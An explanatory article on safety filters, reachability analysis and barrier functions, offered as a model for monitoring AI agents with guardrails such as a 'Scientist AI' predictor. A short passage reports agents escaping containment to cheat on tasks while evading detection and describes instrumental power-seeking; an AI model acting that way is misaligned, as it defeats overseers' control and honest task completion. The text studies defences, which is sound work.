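# Safety filters, reachability analysis and shielding as a precedent for AI agents

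## What is a safety filter, and why is it offered as a model for AI agents?

A safety filter is software that checks each action a controller chooses just before a machine carries it out. If the action would make a failure unavoidable, the filter substitutes a different action. Control engineers developed the idea for robots, cars and aircraft. Researchers have since proposed the same arrangement for language models and for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking their own actions.

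The check is harder than it sounds because a system that hasn't failed yet may already be unsafe. Suppose a drone flies down a corridor at 10 metres per second toward a wall 8 metres away, and can slow by at most 5 metres per second every second. It hasn't hit anything yet, but it needs 10 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall at about 4.5 metres per second even if it brakes at once. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) use a drone flying too fast to stop to illustrate this distinction in *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field.

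The *state* is the set of variables that suffice to predict how a system and its surroundings will evolve. In the drone example, these are the drone's speed and its distance from the wall. The *failure set* contains the states that the system must never enter, which for the drone are collisions. A system in a *doomed state* has not yet failed, but no action can prevent it from failing. The drone is in a doomed state if its remaining distance from the wall is less than v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is its maximum braking deceleration. The failure set and the doomed states together make up the *backward reachable tube*. From any state outside the tube, some policy (a rule that picks an action in each state) can avoid failure forever. A *safe set* is any set of states outside the failure set in which some policy can keep the system forever, and the largest such set is the *maximal safe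 set*.

The size of the safe set matters, because small safe sets are easy to find but mostly useless. For example, a drone can stay safe forever by staying parked. Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving prototypes that failed to find a safe way to merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead.

The last term is *horizon*, which is how far ahead a policy or an analysis takes consequences into account. A controller with a half-second horizon would not detect the danger to the drone, because even without braking the drone would still be 3 metres from the wall after half a second. An engineer could lengthen the controller's horizon, or could work out the formula v²/2a once, in advance, so that the drone only has to check that its next action leaves enough room to brake. The formula already accounts for what happens after that action, so looking one step ahead is enough,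 and the whole precedent relies on this kind of advance calculation.

### The parts of a filter

A filter consists of a *monitor*, a *fallback policy* and an *intervention rule*. In the corridor, the fallback policy is full braking. The monitor checks whether full braking would still succeed after the proposed action. If it would, the intervention rule allows the action, and otherwise it applies the brakes.

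The guarantee comes from repeating one step of reasoning. Suppose that full braking would work from the present state. The monitor approves an action only if full braking would also work from the next state. Otherwise the drone brakes, which works by assumption. In both cases full braking would still work from the next state, so the same reasoning applies at every later step. Hsu and colleagues prove a general version that allows for a *disturbance*, which is anything outside the controller's command that affects the system, such as wind, provided that it stays within stated bounds. The fallback may never run, because the filter only has to keep it available.

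The theorem holds for every possible *task policy*, the controller that pursues the job. Filters are attractive because engineers can therefore write the task policy without considering safety, and the filter without knowing the task. The ideal is a *least-restrictive filter*, which changes an action only if it would take the robot out of the maximal safe set. The best task policy combined with such a filter performs as well as the best policy that anyone could design with safety built in. Nobody can feasibly compute a least-restrictive filter for most robots of practical interest, so working filters guard smaller safe sets and interfere more.

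### Where the idea comes from

The mathematics of safety filters began at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, where Rufus Isaacs studied games in which a pursuer tries to catch an evader. He showed how to turn the yes-or-no question of capture into a number, the smallest distance between the two if both play their best. If the evader is a controller and the pursuer is a hostile disturbance, the game becomes a safety analysis, and Isaacs's number is what engineers now call the safety value function. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin later developed viability theory, which asks from which states a system can respect its constraints forever. He called the set of those states the "viability kernel", and it is the same as the maximal safe set. Around 2000, Claire Tomlin, Ian Mitchell and colleagues turned the game-theoretic equations into practical methods for computing reachable sets. Control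 barrier functions, which Peter Wieland introduced and Aaron Ames refined, give smoother corrections but don't preserve the maximal safe set. Computer scientists, including Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues, built the equivalent for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) in systems with discrete states and actions, and called it a shield.

### The problem it might solve for AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard worry about AI agents with long-range goals. Almost any goal is easier to reach for an agent that stays switched on and has more control over its surroundings, so an agent that plans far enough ahead has a reason to seek both, whatever its designers asked for. These aims are called instrumental goals. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), written after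 a run of real incidents, describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks while trying to evade detection. Escaping containment in order to finish a task is a small example of an instrumental step.

Shortening an agent's horizon reduces its incentive to accumulate power, but also makes it ignore delayed harms. An agent that counts only the next few minutes has little to gain from power it would use later, but it has the same problem as the drone controller that looks only half a second ahead. It might delete a company's backups to free disk space for its current task, because the loss matters only when someone needs them.

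*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) gives two examples of harm that comes from a system's failure to look ahead rather than from ambition. In the first, a car accelerates toward a traffic jam. It hasn't hit anything yet, but it will soon be unable to avoid a collision. In the second, a chatbot helping a child make a snack recommends putting a bowl in the microwave without mentioning that the bowl must not be metal.

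An agent with long foresight is dangerous, but so is an agent without it. The proposed remedy is to keep the agent's own horizon short and let a separate predictor of harm veto its actions. Bengio and colleagues list both measures among their ways of reducing risk. They would limit a system's capacity for dangerous plans by "making sure it can only plan over a short horizon", and would add a second, trustworthy AI as a guardrail to detect dangerous actions.

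### A filter for conversations

Bajcsy and Fisac, who come from control engineering (Fisac is also an author of the 2023 review), adapt the robot filter to AI. The state is no longer speed and distance but the AI's internal representation of the interaction, such as the vector in which a chatbot encodes the conversation so far. The human user replaces the wind, and the analysis assumes the worst response the designers consider conceivable. The failure set contains the states in which the AI infers that someone's critical need may have gone unmet, as when a person suffers injury or financial ruin. The original theorem still holds with these substitutions. If the fallback policy passes the monitor's check at the start, the filtered system stays out of the failure set for any task policy and any human behaviour within the assumed bounds.

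Bajcsy and Fisac claim to be the first to extend the formalism from physical systems to AI in general, and they present the result as a research programme, not a working system. The theorem is close to true by construction, and nearly all of the difficulty shifts to building a monitor that accurately predicts whether the fallback would succeed. They describe their evidence that a language model could help with this as anecdotal. In their example, GPT-4 was given a transcript of a chatbot guiding a user through microwaving popcorn, and it generated a warning that the bowl and plate might not be microwave-safe. They expect only statistical assurances in the foreseeable future, which would not rule out rare disasters. They also expect the filter to improve as models do, which would be a real advantage if they are right.

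Two features of the programme do not fit the remedy neatly. First, the agent can be a long-range planner, because the theorem covers every task policy. Second, the design's foresight still involves a goal, because the fallback policy is trained by reinforcement learning against a simulated adversary to stay as far from failure as possible at every future moment. That goal is narrow and defensive, but its horizon is unlimited.

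### A guardrail that only predicts

Bengio and colleagues try to remove the AI's goals. Their proposed "Scientist AI" has a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which takes a question and returns the probability of an answer. They hold that dangerous agency requires three things: intelligence, the means to act, and goal-directedness, which they define as preferring one outcome in the world to another. The Scientist AI is intelligent, but it is designed to have no preferences and can only report probabilities.

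As a guardrail, the Scientist AI would check each action that an agent proposes. It would estimate the probability that the action violates at least one plausible reading of a safety rule, and block the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI as one of several independent controls and gives the example of an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch.

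The most recent formal statement is by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The predictor may forecast the consequences of actions, including its own answers, but the training process never favours one version of it over another because of what its answers bring about in the world. The veto rule compares releasing an answer with staying silent:

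increase in risk = logit P(harm | release) − logit P(harm | silence), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The system withholds the answer if the increase in the risk of harm reaches a set threshold. For example, if withholding the answer carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm and releasing it carries a 1 in 1,000 chance, the increase is about 2.3 on a natural-log scale.

The argument for expecting a predictor trained this way to have no hidden aims is statistical. To cause a large harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way over many queries. Few possible predictors do so by chance, and nothing in the training steers toward those few. The paper illustrates the odds with a mental-health chatbot that must slip 100 dangerous turns past the guardrail for each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction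 that makes all 10,000 errors is 10 to the power of −20,000. That number is so small mainly because the errors are assumed to be independent, but a single blind spot could produce thousands of matching errors. The theorem does not assume independence, but its bound depends on two quantities that Bengio and colleagues say nobody can directly compute in practice.

The guardrail also lacks the drone filter's assurance of a working fallback. Silence is a reasonable fallback for a system that answers questions, but an agent halfway through a task may have no equivalent, just as a drone cannot make itself safe by switching off its motors. The 2026 paper accepts that an agent needs some conservative default action. The veto rule also does not track cumulative risk, so the paper has to assume separately that many releases, each below the threshold, do not add up to a serious risk. A drone's filter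 needs no such assumption, because every action it approves leaves a working fallback in place. The paper puts the safety of agents built on top of the predictor outside its scope, although those agents are the case considered here.

Another difference, perhaps the most telling, is that a braking-distance check does not have to be as capable as the policy it guards. It holds against any task policy, however clever, because speed and distance are all there is to know about the corridor. In an open-ended world, a cleverer agent can find ways to cause harm that the monitor's model does not contain. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues required the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that if the trusted system is that capable, at a similar cost, it is unclear why anyone would run the untrusted one. Bengio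 and colleagues partly concede this point by suggesting that, for stronger guarantees, one might build the agent itself out of a Scientist AI.

Nobody has yet tested the full design. Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal organisation, in June 2025 to build such a system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that the work was still under way.

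Two claims in the proposal therefore need testing against what engineers have learned from real filters. The first is that a filter can provide foresight about harm without introducing long-range agency. This has to hold for the agent and filter combined, which might plan further ahead than either does alone. The second is that filters can still work when they are moved from corridors and highways to open-ended action, where two numbers can't describe the state and nobody has a complete list of possible failures.

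## How does reachability analysis find the states from which failure cannot be avoided?

Reachability analysis works backward from failure. An engineer starts with the set of states in which the system has failed, adds every state from which no action can keep the system out of that set on the next step, and repeats until there are no more states to add. The resulting set is called the backward reachable tube, and from any state outside it the system can still avoid failure.

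For example, suppose a car is at distance d from a stationary obstacle and approaching it at speed v, with brakes that can slow it at a rate of at most b. It needs v²/2b metres to stop, as the drone in the corridor did, so it is safe when d is at least v²/2b. At 20 metres per second (m/s), with brakes that slow it by 5 m/s every second, the car needs 40 metres. If a wet road reduces the braking to 4 m/s every second, it needs 50.

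### Why a short look ahead fails

Suppose the car is 30 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s, and a monitor predicts one second ahead. Coasting for a second would bring the car to within 10 metres of the obstacle without a collision, so the monitor allows it. But the crash was already unavoidable at 30 metres, where full braking would still have ended in an impact at 10 m/s. At the next check, with the car 10 metres away, the monitor predicts a collision. Full braking now ends in an impact at about 17 m/s, so letting the car coast made the crash worse.

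Predicting four seconds of braking would fix the problem at this speed, because the car takes four seconds to stop. At 40 m/s it takes eight, so no fixed number of seconds is right for every speed. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize filters that judge safety only from the present instant as myopic, and warn that such filters can intervene abruptly and still fail later.

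### From a yes-or-no question to a number

Reachability analysis uses a *margin function*, g(x), to measure how far each state is from failure. The function is negative inside the failure set and positive or zero outside it. For the car, the margin is the distance d. The model lets the car continue through the obstacle, so if d is negative when the car stops, its size is how much more road the car needed.

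The *safety value function*, V(x), is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it starts in state x and is controlled as well as possible to avoid failure. For the car, the best control is full braking, so V = d − v²/2b. At 20 m/s with good brakes, V is 10 at a distance of 50 metres, 0 at 40 metres and −10 at 30 metres. A negative value means that the car has failed or can no longer avoid failing.

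This is the number from Isaacs's pursuit games. He called the yes-or-no contest a "game of kind" and the scored one a "game of degree". A yes-or-no analysis gives the same answer, a crash, at 30 metres and at 39, while the score is −10 at 30 metres and −1 at 39. Hsu and colleagues note that the strategies that are best for the score are also best for the original yes-or-no game. The method is general because an engineer can always use the distance to the edge of the failure set as the margin, as Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) point out in their tutorial, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*. Measuring the margin in feet instead of metres changes the size of the score but not its sign, so the verdict stays the same.

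Some scores are much less useful than others. *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) discusses an older score, the time until the system fails. It is informative about a car that can't avoid crashing, but a safe car never crashes, so every safe state gets the same score and a controller can't use it to identify the safe states near the boundary of the tube. The score can also jump at that boundary, which makes the boundary hard to compute accurately.

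### The game between controller and disturbance

If the brakes might deliver any deceleration between 4 and 5 m/s², the analysis assumes the worst one. It treats the disturbance as the hostile player in Isaacs's game. The controller chooses an action u, and then the disturbance, written w because d already stands for distance, takes the worst permitted value given that action.

The result can depend on whether the controller or the disturbance moves first. Imagine a car that must swerve left or right around a pedestrian, who may also step left or right. The car can always escape if it moves second, but if the pedestrian moves second, the worst case is always a collision. Mitchell and colleagues give the disturbance this advantage because they would rather label too many states unsafe than too few. They let the disturbance depend on the controller's current action but not on its future ones.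 This doesn't require a real disturbance, such as wind, to respond to the controller. Bansal and colleagues explain that one of the possible disturbances will happen to be the worst for the chosen action, and the guarantee has to cover it.

This caution can lead the analysis to count some safe states as unsafe. The CMU Intent Lab, a robotics group at Carnegie Mellon University, says that letting the disturbance see the current action makes the unsafe set slightly more conservative. Letting the disturbance change at every instant can have a larger effect. An aircraft's weight may be uncertain, for example, but it doesn't change abruptly during a flight, and Mitchell and colleagues concede that their treatment may be too pessimistic for quantities that are constant or change slowly.

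When there is a disturbance, a "doomed" state is one from which no policy can guarantee survival, even though the system might well survive. At 45 metres and 20 m/s, a car with good brakes stops with 5 metres to spare, but an analysis that allows for weak brakes gives the same state a value of −5 and puts it in the tube.

### Working backward one step at a time

The formula v²/2b came from school physics, and most systems have no such formula. Engineers instead compute V from a rule that links each state to the states that can follow it. Hsu and colleagues give the rule in discrete time, where it is a form of Isaacs's equation:

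V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) }

Here f(x, u, w) is the next state, given the current state, the action and the disturbance. The equation is easiest to read from the inside out:

- V(f(x, u, w)) is the smallest margin the system will have from the next state onward.
- The minimum over w picks the worst disturbance for a given action.
- The maximum over u picks the action whose worst case is least bad.
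- The outer minimum compares that result with the present margin, g(x), because the system may be at its closest to failure right now.

If there is no disturbance, the minimum over w drops out. *CrossSafe* (2026) uses that simpler form for robot safety filters.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, so a thousand kilometres of good driving could make up for one collision. Because of the outer minimum, reachability analysis instead scores a trajectory by its worst moment.

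V appears on both sides of the equation, so the equation doesn't give V directly. The usual method starts with V₀ = g, the margin at the current state, and substitutes it into the right-hand side to get V₁. Substituting V₁ gives V₂, and so on. Each V_k is the smallest margin over the next k steps when the controller acts to keep that minimum as large as possible.

In the car example, each step lasts one second, and the driver can either coast or brake fully with good brakes. In the first second of braking from 20 m/s, the car covers 17.5 metres and slows to 15 m/s. The table shows a car braking from 30 metres until it stops.

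| Distance and speed | V₀ (margin now) | V₁ | V₂ | V₃ | V₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m, 20 m/s | 30 | 12.5 | 0 | −7.5 | −10 |
| 12.5 m, 15 m/s | 12.5 | 0 | −7.5 | −10 | −10 |
| 0 m, 10 m/s | 0 | −7.5 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| −7.5 m, 5 m/s | −7.5 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| −10 m, stopped | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

In the top row, coasting leads to a margin of 10 metres and braking to 12.5, so braking is better. V₁ is therefore 12.5, the smaller of that margin and the present margin of 30. Braking is also better in every other moving state, so each new entry is the smaller of the state's own margin and the number one row down and one column to the left.

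The V₁ column looks one second ahead, as the short-sighted monitor does, and the state in the top row appears comfortably safe there. Its value turns negative at V₃ and settles at −10 at V₄, which matches d − v²/2b.

The tube grows over the same steps. At 20 m/s, the car needs 17.5 metres to avoid a collision for one second, 30 metres for two seconds, 37.5 for three and 40 for four. It still needs 40 metres for five seconds, because it has stopped by then. With the weaker brakes, the distances are 18, 32, 42, 48 and 50 metres, and the growth ends one step later.

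A car that starts at exactly 40 metres and brakes fully has a value of zero all the way to the obstacle. It passes through 22.5 metres at 15 m/s, 10 metres at 10 m/s and 2.5 metres at 5 m/s, and each of these states lies on the tube's boundary. Dallas and colleagues use this property in a filter for a race car at the limits of its grip. They compute trajectories that only just stay on the track and train a neural network on the states along them, where accuracy matters most.

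### Why the answer holds for all time

The four backward steps covered only four seconds, but the result holds for all time. From one V_k to the next, the values can only fall or stay the same, because lengthening the period can't improve its worst moment. They also can't fall below the lowest margin anywhere in the model. So they settle, and V then satisfies the equation exactly.

If V is at least zero in a state, both quantities inside the outer minimum are also at least zero. The present margin is therefore not negative, which means the system hasn't failed. There is also an action that leads to another state where V is at least zero, whatever the disturbance does. The same reasoning applies at every later step, as it did for the drone's filter.

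The guarantee holds only once the values have stopped changing. Stopping at V₂ would classify the car at 30 metres as safe, although it can avoid failure for only two seconds. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) states that, for a closely related function, the result encodes safety for an infinite duration if the recursion converges. According to Hsu and colleagues, the recursion typically converges in finitely many steps. The states outside the tube are then exactly the maximal safe set, a known result restated in *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2023).

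The starting point also matters, because the equation has false solutions. If no margin in the model is below −1,000, then V = −1,000 everywhere satisfies the equation, which would mean that failure is unavoidable even for a parked car. Starting from g and working down avoids such solutions. But methods that train a neural network usually start from an arbitrary guess, and the plain recursion doesn't reliably converge from there to the right answer.

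The common remedy, which Jaime Fisac and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. *λ-Reachability* (2026), which applies the idea to humanoid robots, interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues. With the disturbance included, the equation becomes:

V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) }

This version has only one solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting guess. *λ-Reachability* notes that the solution approaches the original value as γ approaches 1. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses the same technique for cars.

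A discount factor γ below 1, however, brings back some of the short-sightedness that the method was meant to remove. In the table's top state, the true value is −10. With γ = 0.9, the discounted equation gives about −3, which still marks the state as unsafe. With γ = 0.8, it gives about +3, which marks the state as safe even though the car cannot avoid failure.

A different discount avoids that error. It multiplies each future margin by a positive factor that shrinks with time, which never changes the margin's sign. In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) prove that a recursion of this kind has a single solution, that repeated steps converge to it, and that it matches the continuous-time theory. They study the opposite problem, reaching a target, and say that the argument carries over to avoidance.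 Choi and colleagues point out a drawback for avoidance over unlimited time. The discounted margin shrinks towards zero, so the value is zero throughout the safe set. The function still separates safe states from doomed ones, but it gives the same value to a car with a metre to spare as to one with a kilometre.

### The same rule in continuous time

Real cars don't move in one-second jumps. In continuous time the recursion becomes the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality*, which gives the method its usual name, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability:

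min{ g(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w) } = 0

Here f is the rate at which the state changes, and ∇V is the slope of the value function V in each direction of the state. Their product is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. The calculation runs backward in time from a final moment when V equals g. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) gives the version for reaching a target, and swapping the roles of controller and disturbance turns it into the version used here.

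The smaller of two quantities is zero only when neither is negative and at least one is zero. If g − V is zero, the system is now as close to failure as it will get. Otherwise the closest approach is still to come, and the second quantity must be zero, which means V stays constant as long as the controller and the disturbance both act optimally.

In the car example, once the values have settled, ∂V/∂t is zero and V changes only as the car moves. At 20 m/s, coasting lowers V by 20 metres every second, half braking lowers it by 10, and full braking doesn't lower it at all. At that speed, a car 50 metres away has a V of 10 metres, so it can coast for half a second before it has to brake fully.

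V can have kinks where its slope doesn't exist, for example where swerving left and swerving right are equally good. Mathematicians therefore use a generalised kind of solution, called a viscosity solution, that still picks out the right function. The discrete version converges to the continuous one as the steps shrink. *Contract2Reach* (2026) applies a standard theorem to show this for its own scheme.

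### Two aircraft on a collision course

Mitchell and colleagues tested the method on a classic problem with two aircraft in level flight, an evader and a pursuer. The controller flies the evader, and the pursuer acts as the disturbance. Each aircraft has a fixed speed and can change only its rate of turn, up to a limit. The pursuer wins if it comes within a distance r of the evader.

Two positions and two headings make six numbers, but a collision depends only on where the aircraft are relative to each other. Three numbers are therefore enough: how far the pursuer is ahead of the evader (x₁), how far it is to the evader's left (x₂), and the difference between their headings (x₃). If v_e and v_p are the speeds of the evader and pursuer, and u and w are their turn rates, the three numbers change as follows:

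rate of change of x₁ = −v_e + v_p cos x₃ + u x₂

rate of change of x₂ = v_p sin x₃ − u x₁

rate of change of x₃ = w − u

The terms that contain speeds describe straight flight. The terms u x₂ and u x₁ account for the evader's turning, which makes everything around it appear to swing the other way.

The failure set contains every state in which the pursuer is within distance r, whatever its heading, so it forms an upright cylinder when plotted in three dimensions. *A Toolbox of Level Set Methods version 1.0*, the manual for software that solves such problems, works through a case with r = 5, both speeds equal to 5 and turn rates of up to 1 in either direction. The computed tube extends back 2.8 units of time, in which each aircraft flies 14 units of distance. Each player's best move is to turn as hard as it can one way or the other, depending on the slope of V. The tube extends far ahead of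 an aircraft and hardly at all behind it, because an aircraft can't stop or reverse.

An analysis that checks only whether the aircraft are too close at the final moment would miss a collision halfway through, since in the model they can fly through each other and separate again. In their proof, Mitchell and colleagues avoid this by letting the pursuer freeze the game at any moment, so a pursuer that has caught the evader can stop there and the collision counts. With this option, the analysis gives the *tube*, the states from which failure can happen at some time within the period, rather than only those from which it can happen at the end.

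When the two aircraft are identical, mathematicians can also find the boundary of the tube exactly. Mitchell and colleagues compared their computed boundary with about 240,000 exact points. The average error was less than 3% of the width of a grid cell, and the largest was about one cell. The errors can make the computed tube either too large or too small in places, so it may leave out a thin layer of states from which failure cannot be avoided.

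They then tested the method on real air traffic, where controllers must keep aircraft five nautical miles apart. For each pair of aircraft, they played the game twice, with each aircraft as the pursuer in turn, and flagged a conflict if either was inside the other's tube. In about 1,600 cases from the Oakland control centre, which covers northern California and Nevada, the method caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms.

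Three false alarms is remarkably few for a method that treats every other pilot as hostile, so this is a strong result for detecting conflicts. It is weaker evidence about whether aircraft can escape them. In the worked example, a flight from Anchorage to Los Angeles comes into conflict with one from Philadelphia to San Francisco, and the human controller resolves it by telling the second aircraft to descend. The model is two-dimensional, so it doesn't include descending. When the analysis classifies a state as doomed, it means only that no action in the model can avoid failure.

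### What an engineer gets from the value function

Once V is known, the safe set is every state where V is at least zero. V also gives a best escape policy, which is to take the action in each state that maximises V at the next state against the worst disturbance. In continuous time, as Borquez and colleagues describe, the policy steers in the direction in which V rises fastest. For the car this always means full braking. The policy is useful even when a crash is unavoidable, since full braking at 30 metres reduces the impact speed to 10 m/s. But it maximises only the margin, and how a filter can use it without disrupting the car's journey is a separate problem.

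V can also be used to check any single action, which is acceptable if V at the next state is at least zero for every possible disturbance. Suppose the car is 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s with good brakes, and the task policy proposes to coast for one second. The short-sighted monitor predicts that the car will be 30 metres from the obstacle, detects no collision and allows the action. A monitor with the value function predicts the same state but rejects the action because the value there is −10. Braking instead would leave the car 32.5 metres away at 15 m/s, where the value is 10.

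## How little can a filter intervene and still keep a system safe?

At 50 metres and 20 m/s, the car has to brake, but not fully. For the next second, braking at 2.4 m/s² is enough, which is less than half of what the brakes can deliver. The designer of a filter therefore has to decide both when to change an action and what to replace it with. The value function determines when to change it, but there are several ways to choose the replacement, each with its own drawbacks.

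### The least-restrictive filter

The filter that blocks the fewest actions follows directly from V:

φ(x, u) = u, if V(f(x, u, w)) ≥ 0 for every possible disturbance w

φ(x, u) = π*(x), otherwise

Here u is the action the task policy proposes, φ(x, u) is the action the car carries out, and π* is the best escape policy, which serves as the fallback.

Hsu and colleagues' definition is a little looser, because it accepts any replacement that keeps the next state in the maximal safe set. A filter that brakes at 2.4 m/s² therefore qualifies just as well as one that brakes fully. "Least restrictive" refers to how many actions the filter blocks, not how much it changes them.

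The best task policy behind such a filter does as well as the best policy designed with safety built in. The best safe policy never proposes an action that could leave the maximal safe set, because no policy can guarantee safety outside it. The filter therefore passes every action this policy proposes, and the policy performs as well with the filter as without it. So the best policy behind the filter must be at least as good as the best safe policy. It can't be better, because any policy combined with the filter is itself a safe policy.

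The result concerns the policy that performs best with the filter in place. A policy designed without the filter may do badly once it is added. For example, a delivery drone might plan to fly through a narrow gap at full speed, but the filter might slow it so much that a longer route would have been quicker.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to policies that learn by trial and reward. A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges with a perfect filter in place, and the system never leaves the safe set during learning. When run through the same filter, the learned policy can come as close as desired to the reward of the best safe policy. The proof assumes that learning starts inside the safe set and that the rules of the environment stay fixed.

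They tested the idea on a simulated two-wheeled robot that had to reach a goal among pillars, or circle quickly inside a walled square. The robot observed more than 40 variables, too many to compute a perfect filter, so they trained neural networks to approximate one. A filter that relied on the learned value function allowed some collisions, though fewer than occurred with two standard methods that had no filter. A second filter approved an action only after simulating that the fallback could still bring the robot to a stop. It allowed no collisions in any of five training runs on either task, and the robot earned at least as much reward as with the standard methods. This is good evidence that a filter need not impair learning. But two simple tasks can't show how much an imperfect filter would impair learning on other tasks, and the theorem covers only a perfect filter.

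### Why a filter works for every task policy

A filter doesn't have to be least-restrictive to be safe. Hsu and colleagues prove a general theorem, which a slightly simplified version makes easy to follow. The filter needs two properties:

- The monitor approves an action only if the fallback policy would keep the system safe forever from every state to which the action could lead.
- The filter applies only actions that the monitor has approved, or else the fallback's own action.

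If the fallback would keep the system safe from the starting state, the filtered system never fails, whatever the task policy proposes.

The proof is the same as for the drone, except that any fallback can take the place of full braking. If the filter approves an action, the first property ensures that the fallback would still work afterward. If the filter uses the fallback instead, the system has taken the first step of a safe path and can continue along it.

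The proof doesn't use the task policy or the maximal safe set, and it holds even if the fallback is poor. Suppose the car's fallback brakes at only 2.5 m/s². The car then needs 80 metres instead of 40 to stop from 20 m/s. The filter has to intervene twice as far from the obstacle, which leaves the car less freedom, but the safety guarantee still holds.

### Control barrier functions

The least-restrictive filter lets the car coast right up to the edge of the safe set and then brakes as hard as it can. A *control barrier function* produces an earlier and gentler correction. It is a function h(x) that is positive inside a safe set and zero on its edge, and the filter limits how fast h may fall:

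rate of change of h ≥ −α h(x)

The constant α is the decay rate. With α = 0.5 per second, h may fall at a rate of at most half its current value per second. This limit shrinks with h and reaches zero at the edge, where h is zero, so h can fall towards zero but can't become negative.

For the car, h = d − v²/2b works. At 60 metres and 20 m/s, with b = 5 m/s², h is 20 metres, so the filter allows h to fall by at most 10 metres per second. Coasting would reduce h by 20 metres per second. Every 1 m/s² of braking cuts that loss by 4 metres per second, so the car must brake at at least 2.5 m/s². The least-restrictive filter would let the car coast for another second.

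When several actions satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the task policy's proposal:

minimise ½ |u − u_task|² over u, subject to ∇h · f(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)

Here f is again the rate at which the state changes, and ∇h · f is the resulting rate of change of h. In many machines, including the car, f changes linearly with u. The problem is then a *quadratic program*, which minimises a squared quantity under linear constraints, and a computer can solve it at every control step. With one constraint, the solution has a formula. If the proposed action falls short of the constraint, the filter shifts it in the direction that raises h most effectively, and only as far as necessary. For the car, coasting falls short by 10 metres per second and each unit of braking recovers 4, so the filter again applies 2.5 units of braking.

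The decay rate α sets how cautious the filter is. At 20 m/s and α = 0.5, the filter starts to brake 80 metres from the obstacle. With α = 2 it starts at 50 metres, and as α grows without limit its behaviour approaches that of the least-restrictive filter, which brakes at the last moment. With α = 0 it would brake fully at any distance. Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability Barrier Networks*, train a neural network that takes the decay rate as an input, so an engineer can adjust the filter's caution without retraining. In their simulations of three cars crossing paths, a higher rate let the cars pass closer to each other.

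The hard part is finding h. If h were just the distance d, then at 30 metres and 20 m/s it could fall by at most 15 metres per second. But the car is covering 20, and braking can't change its speed instantly, so the program would have no solution. The term v²/2b fixes this by including the car's stopping distance in h.

No general method produces barrier functions for complicated machines, but one source is the safety value function V. Borquez and colleagues prove that wherever V is smooth, it satisfies the barrier condition for any decay rate of zero or more, so the program stays solvable without tuning. The car's h is this V, so its filter covers the whole maximal safe set, while hand-built barrier functions usually cover less.

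A barrier function can also come from the fallback policy. *Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier proof that *any* policy yields a barrier function, which is the smallest margin the system will ever have while it follows that policy. For the car that brakes at only 2.5 m/s², this gives h = d − v²/5. The paper's method computes the margin while the machine is running, by simulating the policy for a limited time that must be long enough to include the moment when the margin is smallest.

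### Checking the fallback at run time

If nobody can compute V or find a good h, a filter can test the fallback at every step. *Model predictive shielding* simulates the proposed action and then the fallback for a fixed number of steps. The action passes if the simulated system reaches a known safe set without failing on the way. This set can be tiny, such as the states in which the car is at rest. At 20 m/s, coasting for one second from 60 metres leaves 40 metres, which is just enough to stop, so the action passes. From 55 metres, it would leave only 35 metres, so the action would fail the test.

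This use of a limited horizon is much safer than the short look ahead that failed earlier. Suppose the simulation covers only three seconds of braking. A car at 20 m/s needs four seconds to stop, so coasting fails the check even on an empty road, and the filter slows the car to 15 m/s or less. Too short a horizon makes this monitor overly cautious because it requires arrival in a safe set, whereas a monitor that only looks for collisions can allow dangerous actions.

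A *predictive safety filter* searches for a new plan at each step instead of relying on a fixed fallback. The plan must avoid the failure set and end in the known safe set, and its first action should be as close as possible to the one the task policy proposed. The filter applies that first action and then plans again. If the next search finds no plan, the machine can carry out the rest of the previous one. Engineers add a margin around the predicted path to allow for disturbances.

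A filter that searches for a plan can avoid relying on a poor fallback, but it needs more computation. Knoedler and colleagues note that the computation typically grows with the cube of the number of steps in the plan, and that the search may find only a locally best plan. Their own filter simulates a policy and solves a quadratic program whose size doesn't depend on how far ahead the simulation runs, but the filter is only as permissive as that policy.

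### Fewer corrections or smaller ones?

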